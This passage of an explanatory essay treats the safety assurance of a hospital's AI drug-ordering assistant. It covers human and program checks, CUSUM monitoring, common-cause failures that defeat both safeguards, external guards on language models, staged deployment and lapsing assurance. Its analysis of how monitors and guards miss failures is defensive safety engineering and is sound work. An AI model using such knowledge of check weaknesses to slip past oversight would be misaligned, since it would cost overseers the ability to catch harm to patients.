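The pharmacist's check can deteriorate too. If the pharmacist's miss rate doubles from 1 in 5 to 2 in 5, the same 5 harmful drafts a year will lead to 2 harmful orders instead of 1, even though the assistant has not changed. The pharmacist would also catch 3 harmful drafts a year instead of 4, so the log of rejected drafts would make the assistant seem to have improved.

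Some evidence that AI can weaken people's skills comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after they started using it regularly to help find polyps. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that the doctors were experienced and that the study covered four centres in Poland from September 2021 to March 2022.

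Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations. Afterwards, that rate fell to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small. The decline remained after adjusting for factors including the patients' age and sex.

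The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the decline. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload, could also have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advises caution about blaming AI alone. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas, which the doctors can't know for certain.

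If the proportion of patients with adenomas stayed the same, the share of those patients whose adenomas the doctors detected fell by about 21% in relative terms. A similar decline would reduce the share of harmful drafts that the hospital's pharmacist catches from 80% to about 63%. The pharmacist would then miss about 37% of them instead of 20%, nearly doubling the harm. A moderate loss of skill can have a large effect when the person previously caught most of the errors.

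The study is only loosely comparable to the pharmacist's situation, because it measured how well doctors worked without AI, while the pharmacist checks an AI's work. Its results apply more directly to an outage, when doctors must write orders themselves after months of relying on the assistant. By then, an outage within the 8.76-hour limit could be more dangerous than it would have been when the hospital set that limit.

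People also disagree about how much a loss of unassisted skill matters. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said some might not care as long as doctors find more cancers overall, but that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The argument for accepting the loss is stronger where the AI is accurate and almost always available, but it is weak for the hospital, whose tolerance depends on a person catching the assistant's mistakes.

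### Why counting is slow

Suppose the hospital could count every harmful draft, including those the pharmacist missed, and investigated if it counted 10 or more in a year. If harmful drafts doubled from an average of 5 a year to 10, and drafts failed independently, the count would reach 10 in only about 54% of years, so the hospital could easily count 8 or 9 and not investigate.

It could lower the alarm level, but it would then have more false alarms in years when nothing had changed:

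| Harmful drafts that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 10 a year | Chance of a false alarm at 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 78% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 54% | 3% |
| 12 or more | 30% | 0.5% |

A decline in checking is easier to detect because the hospital can test for it by planting drafts with known errors. Suppose it plants 50 and investigates if the pharmacists miss 16 or more. The test would trigger an investigation about 3% of the time at their usual miss rate of 1 in 5, and about 90% of the time if that rate had doubled. Staff must make sure that the planted drafts never reach a patient. The test also measures only how well pharmacists catch the kinds of error the hospital already knows about.

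### Tests that run continuously

A yearly count is a poor way to detect a change that begins in October, because most of the year's results come from before the change. Sequential tests update the evidence after every event and can raise an alarm at any time. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, keeps a running score.

The score compares two explanations: that the assistant still produces 5 harmful drafts a year, or that it now produces 10. The probability of a harmful draft on any given day is twice as high under the second explanation, so each harmful draft doubles the relative support for it. Time without a harmful draft reduces that support. After n harmful drafts in t years, the second explanation accounts for the results better than the first by a factor of:

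2ⁿ × e⁻⁵ᵗ

Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a score of n − 7.2t. Each harmful draft adds 1 point, and the score falls by about 0.6 points a month. The hospital resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. Otherwise, several good years would build up a large negative score that could hide a later decline.

The hospital raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen level. Under the same assumptions as the yearly count, the averages are:

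| Alarm level | Time between false alarms at 5 a year | Delay after a rise to 10 a year, from a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 years | 9 months |
| 4 | 10.5 years | 13 months |
| 5 | 23 years | 17 months |

The hospital can get faster detection only by accepting more false alarms. At level 5, the assistant would produce an average of 14 harmful drafts before the alarm, and about 3 would reach patients. A better formula could not reduce these numbers much, because serious errors are rare and each one provides little evidence. The test is also designed to detect a particular change. A sudden fault that caused a harmful draft every day would set off the alarm within days, while a rise from 5 to 6 a year might go unnoticed for many years.

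Counting more frequent events reveals a change sooner. Suppose the pharmacists correct 2,000 drafts a year for any reason, including trivial ones, which is about 38 a week. If the number doubled to about 77, the hospital could tell within a week that something had changed. This helps only if trivial and serious errors tend to increase together, which the hospital would have to check. A fall in corrections could mean either that the drafts are better or that the pharmacists are reading them less carefully.

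False alarms take time to investigate, and after nine in a row, staff may investigate the tenth alarm less carefully. The hospital should therefore choose the alarm level based on how many investigations its staff will take seriously, as well as how much harm it can accept before an investigation begins.

### Baselines that move

People can also miss a gradual decline if they keep changing the baseline. Suppose the hospital accepts each yearly update as long as it is no more than 10% worse than the version it replaces. Starting from 1 harmful order a year, eight acceptable updates could raise the average to 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, more than double the tolerance. Nobody could reliably measure a 10% increase in such rare events, either. The hospital can avoid this cumulative decline by comparing every version with its original tolerance.

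AI developers face a similar problem when they judge marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing tools. Considering marginal risk is sensible because withholding a new model may prevent little harm if attackers can already use an equally dangerous one from another company.

But the existing tools include other developers' latest models, so the baseline rises whenever one of them releases a more dangerous model. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total kept growing. If 20 successive releases each added 10% to the risk, the total would be 6.7 times its starting level.

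Koessler and colleagues suggest a legal test that counts only harm that would not have happened without the model. This test can miss harm in a similar way. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models and an attacker uses one of them. The attacker could have used the other instead, so removing either model alone would not have prevented the harm, and neither company counts it.

Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk before any of these models existed, would show how total risk has grown. Such a baseline is less useful for deciding whether to release a single model, because most of the increase may already have happened and withholding one more model would not reverse it. A developer therefore has reason to consider marginal risk in that decision. Someone must also compare the total risk with a fixed tolerance, but a single developer is badly placed to do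 that because it controls only its own models.

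## Limiting harm without a full list of failures

Even if the hospital can't list every way its assistant might fail, it can limit the harm that a failure does. Adelard takes this approach in its report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It doubts that anyone can yet show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, so it asks what the rest of the plant must do when the AI is wrong. It describes three claims that an operator could make:

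- the system can tolerate any failure of the AI
- the AI could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent it
- the AI could cause a hazard, but the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the AI averts greater risks

An operator can make different claims about different hazards.

### What each claim requires

To claim that a system can tolerate any failure, the operator doesn't need to know how the AI fails, but does need to know everything it could output and show that all of it is safe. Ordinary software might cap a value, or a physical stop might keep a valve from opening too far. Adelard points out that a random number generator could meet the same condition, so the operator must also show that the AI is better than the conventional alternatives. The hospital couldn't claim that its system tolerates any failure, because a cap on doses would prevent overdoses,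 but a normal dose of penicillin can kill a patient who is allergic to it.

If the operator relies on other components to prevent the hazard, something has to detect the danger in time, and the system needs a safe state to move to. Detection requires a list of failure modes only if the check looks for particular errors, such as misplaced decimal points in a dose. A program that rejects any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's weight catches overdoses whether they come from a misplaced decimal point, confused units or a cause nobody has imagined. This check needs a list of safe doses, which is much easier to write than a list of failures.

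The ALARP claim depends most on understanding the AI's failures, because the operator has to weigh them against the risks that the AI removes. The hospital could count harmful drafts of every kind, but it would also need to know how many harmful orders doctors write without the assistant. Adelard thinks an AI that is only slightly better on some inputs is unlikely to pass this test, particularly if the operator can't identify every case where it will fail. The claim is more plausible for an AI that only warns doctors about unusual orders and leaves the decision to them, but doctors may still come to rely on the warnings and check their own orders less carefully.

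### Guarded designs

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should treat an AI component as an untrusted black box and check or guard it from outside while it runs. The guard can be conventional software that engineers know how to verify. The guard does less than the AI, so engineers can have more confidence in it.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a design of this kind for driverless cars. A "doer" plans the car's path, a "checker" approves or rejects the plan, and a "fallback" takes over with a low-risk manoeuvre when necessary. In the hospital, the assistant would be the doer, a dose-checking program would be the checker, and a doctor who writes the order by hand would be the fallback.

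Guards can watch different parts of the system. Adelard distinguishes monitors of the AI's inputs, its internal state and its outputs, and has doubts about all of them:

- An input monitor could refuse children's orders if the hospital had tested the assistant only on adults. It is much harder to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on software that tries to.
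- An internal monitor might use the AI's own confidence score. Operators shouldn't treat that score as a probability, because there is little evidence of how it relates to the chance of being right.
- An output monitor can keep the AI within limits that engineers know to be safe, but tight limits remove some of the benefit of using AI.

An output monitor is the most useful of these for the hospital. The hospital uses an AI because no simple program can always choose the right order, but a simple program can detect many dangerous orders without working out which order would be best.

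Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital puts a checking program between the assistant and the pharmacist, and that this program misses 1 harmful draft in 100. The pharmacist may still receive at most 5 harmful drafts in 100,000 orders, so the assistant may produce 100 times as many:

0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005, or 5 in 1,000

Under the zero-failure rule, about 600 failure-free trials would support this rate, compared with 60,000 without the program. Pharmacists could check 600 drafts in about 20 hours.

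The hospital now has to justify the figure for the program. To show with 95% confidence that the program misses no more than 1 harmful draft in 100, testers would have to give it 300 harmful drafts and see it catch them all. They could write 300 drafts with deliberate errors, but these would contain only errors that someone had thought of. Harmful drafts that the assistant itself produced would be better evidence, but a good assistant produces few of them. At 5 harmful drafts in 1,000, collecting 300 would take 60,000 orders, the same number that the hospital hoped to avoid testing.

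### When one mistake defeats both safeguards

The calculation also assumes that the program is equally likely to catch any harmful draft. This assumption doesn't hold for common-cause failures, in which the same thing defeats both safeguards. For example, the assistant and the program might both read a wrong weight from the patient's record or follow an outdated guideline.

Suppose 10% of the assistant's harmful drafts come from causes that also defeat the program, which still misses 1 in 100 of the rest. The program then misses:

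0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, or 10.9% of harmful drafts

The permitted rate for the assistant falls to 0.00005 / 0.109, or about 4.6 in 10,000. This table shows how quickly shared causes use up the gain:

| Harmful drafts that defeat both | Permitted harmful drafts in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 600 |
| 1% | 251 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 46 | 6,500 |
| 50% | 10 | 30,000 |
| All | 5 | 60,000 |

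The hospital might assume that there are no shared causes and let the assistant make 500 harmful drafts a year. If shared causes actually accounted for 10% of those drafts, about 55 would reach the pharmacist and about 11 would reach patients, which is 11 times the tolerance.

Making the program more thorough would barely help. If it caught every harmful draft except the 10% that get past both, the permitted rate would rise only from 46 to 50 in 100,000. The hospital would gain much more by halving the shared causes, for instance by having the program take the patient's weight from a different source.

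The pharmacist may share some weaknesses too. Drafts that get past both the assistant and the program are probably more plausible than most, so the pharmacist might miss half of them instead of 1 in 5. The permitted rate would then fall to about 18 in 100,000.

Making two AI systems fail independently is difficult. Adelard says developers could train them on different subsets of the data or present the same data in a different order, but the effects are unpredictable. Incomplete requirements and incorrect training data are much more significant shared causes of failure, and avoiding them may require more fundamental differences between the systems.

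The problem may not show up in the hospital's records. The checking program can make a mistake by blocking a safe draft or by passing a harmful one. If the log records only that the program made 40 mistakes, they could all be of either kind. Salako and Muhammad examined how missing details of this kind affect safety claims about driverless cars. They found that even assessors who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

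A successful intervention also removes evidence of whether it was needed. If a car brakes and doesn't crash, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Assessors have to work out what would probably have happened if it hadn't braked. When the hospital's program blocks a draft, no patient receives it, so a pharmacist has to judge whether it would have caused harm.

### Guardrails for language models

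Developers of language models often describe their safeguards as guardrails. The University of York's announcement of work on the subject, *New white paper* (2024), questions whether this view is too simple. It looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control risk, especially for general-purpose AI.

The word might mean an instruction to the model not to recommend dangerous doses, further training, or a separate program that blocks such doses. The instruction and the training both rely on the model they are supposed to restrain. Because neither can remove all of a language model's many rare defects, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems built around such models can't perform dependably without some external check.

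For many tasks, however, the checker would also need AI, so it might fail for the same reasons as the system it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. This condition is hard to meet because no one can yet demonstrate the reliability of either. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention two easier cases. Traditional software can check some solutions that only AI could find, and testers can probe for bias by running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs. The hospital could give the assistant the same medical record with two different ethnicities and compare the pain relief it recommends.

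Guards also need time to act. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent proposals for using language models to help control vehicles. It finds significant challenges that limit the models' usefulness where safety depends on a real-time response. At the hospital, by contrast, most orders can wait a few minutes for a check. In an emergency they can't, so the doctor should write the order without the assistant.

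### Staged deployment

The hospital can also limit harm by starting small, for example by using the assistant on one ward and extending it to others as failure-free orders accumulate. An undiscovered fault would then reach fewer patients. A group of hospitals could stage deployment in the same way. Strigini (2023) presents staged deployment as a way to contain the risk of an accident across a whole fleet.

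To decide when to expand, the hospital needs to estimate how likely the next stage is to go well. A simple method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean orders, the chance that the next m are also clean is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With 10,000 clean orders behind it, the hospital would have a 10,001 / 11,001 chance, or about 91%, that the next 1,000 are clean.

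This prior is hard to defend because it implies, before the first order, that the assistant will probably harm about half of all patients. If the hospital believed that, it shouldn't have bought the assistant. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts only from a belief that the assessor can justify. According to Salako and Muhammad, this gives a lower limit on the chance of operating without failure for a fixed future period, and that limit rises as safe use accumulates.

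The same principle can be applied to the hospital. Suppose it has confidence θ that the assistant's rate of harmful drafts is no higher than ε, which is 1 in 100,000. All the doubt goes on some worse rate x. The chance that the next m orders are clean is then at least the lowest value, over all possible x, of:

[θ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵐ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

For the next 1,000 orders, this gives:

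| Clean orders so far | Uniform prior | Lower limit, 50% initial confidence | Lower limit, 90% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 82% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 96% | 99% |

The conservative figures are higher here because the hospital started with some confidence in the assistant. With only 10% initial confidence, the limit after 10,000 clean orders would be about 89%, slightly below the uniform prior's 91%. The conservative method is still more cautious, because it requires an initial belief that the hospital can defend. Without one, it would give no assurance, whereas the uniform prior would still give 91%.

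The worst value of x changes as the orders accumulate. At first it is 1, meaning the assistant gets every order wrong, but the first few orders would reveal that. After 10,000 orders without a failure, the worst value is about 1 in 10,000. An assistant with that failure rate exceeds the hospital's allowance but could still have got through 10,000 orders by luck.

Strigini (2025) gives an example of how much the remaining doubt matters. Suppose a safety analysis gives 90% confidence that a mission has only a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident, but the chance would be 1 in 100 if the analysis were wrong. The average is about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. Safe operation under strict monitoring would reduce that doubt. A backup claim would also help. For example, evidence that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is false would lower the average to about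 1 in 100,000.

Experts can be badly wrong about a system before it enters service. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) illustrates this with the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. A limited first stage gives the hospital a chance to discover such a mistake while few patients are exposed.

However, success on one ward may not transfer to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations. Even so, in its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting count as only about 120 in the new one. The hospital should expect the assistant's record in adult surgery to count for less, if anything, when it moves the assistant to newborns.

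Staff may also be more careful during a pilot than they will be a year later. If they don't recognise a harmful order, they will count it as harmless and expand the pilot too soon.

### Assurance that lapses

The hospital's evidence applies to a particular assistant, used in a particular way. It should therefore state the conditions under which each finding is valid, for example:

- the supplier has not changed the model or its instructions
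- the assistant drafts orders only for adults
- the hospital's drug list and dosing guidelines are the same
- pharmacists miss no more than 1 in 5 planted errors
- no more than 12 months have passed since the last full test

If a condition fails, the finding lapses until someone reviews it. If the assurance instead stayed in force until someone proved the assistant dangerous, an overworked hospital could keep using the assistant for months after an update. An AI Assurance Level needs similar conditions, because a company can change its practices after an audit.

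Engineers normally work out which parts of a system an update affects and retest those. Adelard explains that this rarely works for machine learning because a change to the training data, or even to its order, can introduce errors in apparently unrelated tasks. Assessors may have to repeat all the tests, and also the hazard analysis, since the tests may reveal new kinds of error. Adelard suggests that operators consider the cost of this reassessment before adopting an AI system, as some systems may be practical only if they rarely change.

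Some changes happen without an update, so the hospital also needs measurements that show when a claim has stopped being true. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. An indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if no accident has occurred. To monitor the claim that the checking program works, the hospital might count the harmful drafts the pharmacist finds after the program has passed them.

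Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, distinguish two kinds of objection to a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a run of harmful orders. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the argument for the claim, such as a new patient group that the tests did not include. The hospital should respond to both. Harmful orders are a reason to stop the assistant at once, while a new patient group might only require staff to check every order for those patients until a test is complete.

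Stopping the assistant is safe only if the hospital can manage without it. Adelard expects that most AI systems will have to hand over to a person, because no conventional program can do the same job, and says operators need to be able to do the task themselves. If an order takes five minutes longer to write by hand, the hospital will need about 23 extra hours of staff time a day. It should practise working without the assistant to find out whether it has that time.

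A two-hour drill every three months would use 8 of the 8.76 hours of downtime allowed each year, which would give staff a reason to skip the drills that make an outage safe. The hospital could avoid this by excluding planned drills from the limit or running them on one ward at a time.

### A procedure for setting the level

These methods can be combined into a procedure that starts from a tolerance and doesn't need a complete list of failure modes:

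1. Set limits on the consequences, including a limit on the harm from any one fault.
2. Limit exposure, including the number of people a single output can affect.
3. Find out how soon staff would detect a fault and stop the system, and improve detection until the limit on harm from one fault is realistic.
4. Work back through the other safeguards, allowing for shared causes, to find the failure rate that the AI may have.
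5. Convert that rate into a level of evidence.
6. Deploy in stages, and state when the level lapses.

Suppose the hospital decides that each fault should seriously harm at most 3 patients on average before staff catch it. That limit meets its tolerance of 1 harmful order a year only if such faults occur no more than once every three years.

Harm from a fault depends on how often it spoils an order and how long it goes unnoticed. The hospital knows neither for an unlisted fault. It can get around this by having a second pharmacist review a random share f of approved orders, using the full patient record, before patients receive the drugs. The average number of harmful orders that get through before the first one is caught is:

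(1 − f) / f

If the second pharmacist reviews 1 order in 4, each harmful order has a 1 in 4 chance of being in the sample. On average, 3 harmful orders reach patients before one is caught, however common the fault is. A fault that causes one harmful order a day would last about 4 days, and one that causes one a month would last about 4 months, but each would harm 3 patients on average. There is about a 4% chance that more than 10 harmful orders would get through before one is caught.

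This result assumes that the second pharmacist recognises every harmful order and that staff stop the assistant immediately. If the pharmacist recognises only 4 in 5, the average rises from 3 to 4. If no pharmacist would recognise the harm, random review does not limit it.

Delays in responding matter most when a fault affects many orders at once. The assistant drafts about 11 orders an hour. If every draft were harmful, the other checks missed them, and staff took two hours to react, about 23 more patients could receive harmful orders. The hospital should therefore not let staff copy one draft to many patients without checking each order, and it should release new versions of the assistant slowly.

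For the fourth step, suppose the hospital adds the checking program and assumes that 10% of harmful drafts defeat both. The assistant may then produce 46 harmful drafts in 100,000, and the hospital needs about 6,500 clean trials. It could turn such numbers into levels with an invented scale:

| Level | Clean trials needed | Hospital design that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1,000 | Checking program with no shared causes |
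| 2 | 1,001–10,000 | Checking program with 10% shared causes |
| 3 | 10,001–100,000 | Pharmacist alone |
| None | More than 100,000 | Redesign the system or don't use AI |

The tolerance is the same in every row, so the required level also depends on the design. This gives the hospital a reason to improve its safeguards, but also to underestimate shared causes, so someone who doesn't benefit from a lower level should estimate them. The credit for the checking program should also remain provisional until the hospital has tested the program on enough real mistakes.

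At level 2, the hospital can collect its evidence from live orders in about 24 days, while the assistant drafts in the background. That leaves time to test each version even if the supplier updates the model every three months. At level 3, three months is too short to test each version.

The hospital could then introduce the assistant in stages. The second pharmacist might review all of the first 1,000 orders, half of the next 10,000 and a quarter after that. If a fault appeared, an average of 0, 1 or 3 harmful orders, depending on the stage, would get through before the pharmacist caught one, provided the pharmacist recognised every harmful order they reviewed. When the assurance lapses, the hospital can return to reviewing every order, which is less disruptive than switching the assistant off.

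### Cost, lost benefit and irreversible harm

These safeguards take most of a full-time job. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing 25,000 orders a year takes about 830 hours, and testing four updates a year on 6,500 drafts each takes about another 870. The total is about one minute for every order, so an assistant that saves doctors less than that per order would take more time to supervise than it saves.

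Safeguards can also reduce the AI's benefit. If the checking program wrongly blocks 3% of drafts, doctors will have to write 3,000 orders a year by hand. They may start to override the program without reading its warnings. Adelard notes a similar problem in nuclear plants, where needless shutdowns could cancel out the benefit of an AI that detects faults early.

Caution can harm patients if the assistant is safer than doctors working alone. Suppose 10 seriously harmful orders would reach patients each year without the assistant, and 1 would with it. A six-month delay would then harm 4 or 5 more patients. But the hospital won't know these figures before it uses the assistant, and an early stage with full review is a reasonable way to find out. This is a much stronger argument against expanding slowly after good results than against starting small.

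Irreversible harm is a more serious objection, because withdrawing the assistant can't undo it. An average of 3 harmed patients per fault may be acceptable if they recover after extra treatment, but not if the harm is permanent. Random review brings the number to zero only if the second pharmacist reviews every order and misses nothing. For drugs where one wrong dose is often fatal, the hospital should review every order or not use the assistant.

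Detection may also come too late for harm that develops slowly. If a drug damages patients' kidneys over five years, thousands of orders may show no sign of harm when the hospital decides to expand its use of the assistant. The hospital could limit how many patients receive unfamiliar long-term treatments on the assistant's advice, but it would have to choose that limit without evidence from its own experience with the assistant.

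Staged deployment is least suitable when the first failure could cause most of the possible harm. Restricting an AI system to a few users would make it less likely to give someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, but might not reduce the damage if it did. Bloomfield and Rushby consider existential threats remote and are sceptical of much of the attention regulators give them. They still say that threats of this size would require massive assurance even at low probability, and that the protections would have to be largely outside the AI system.
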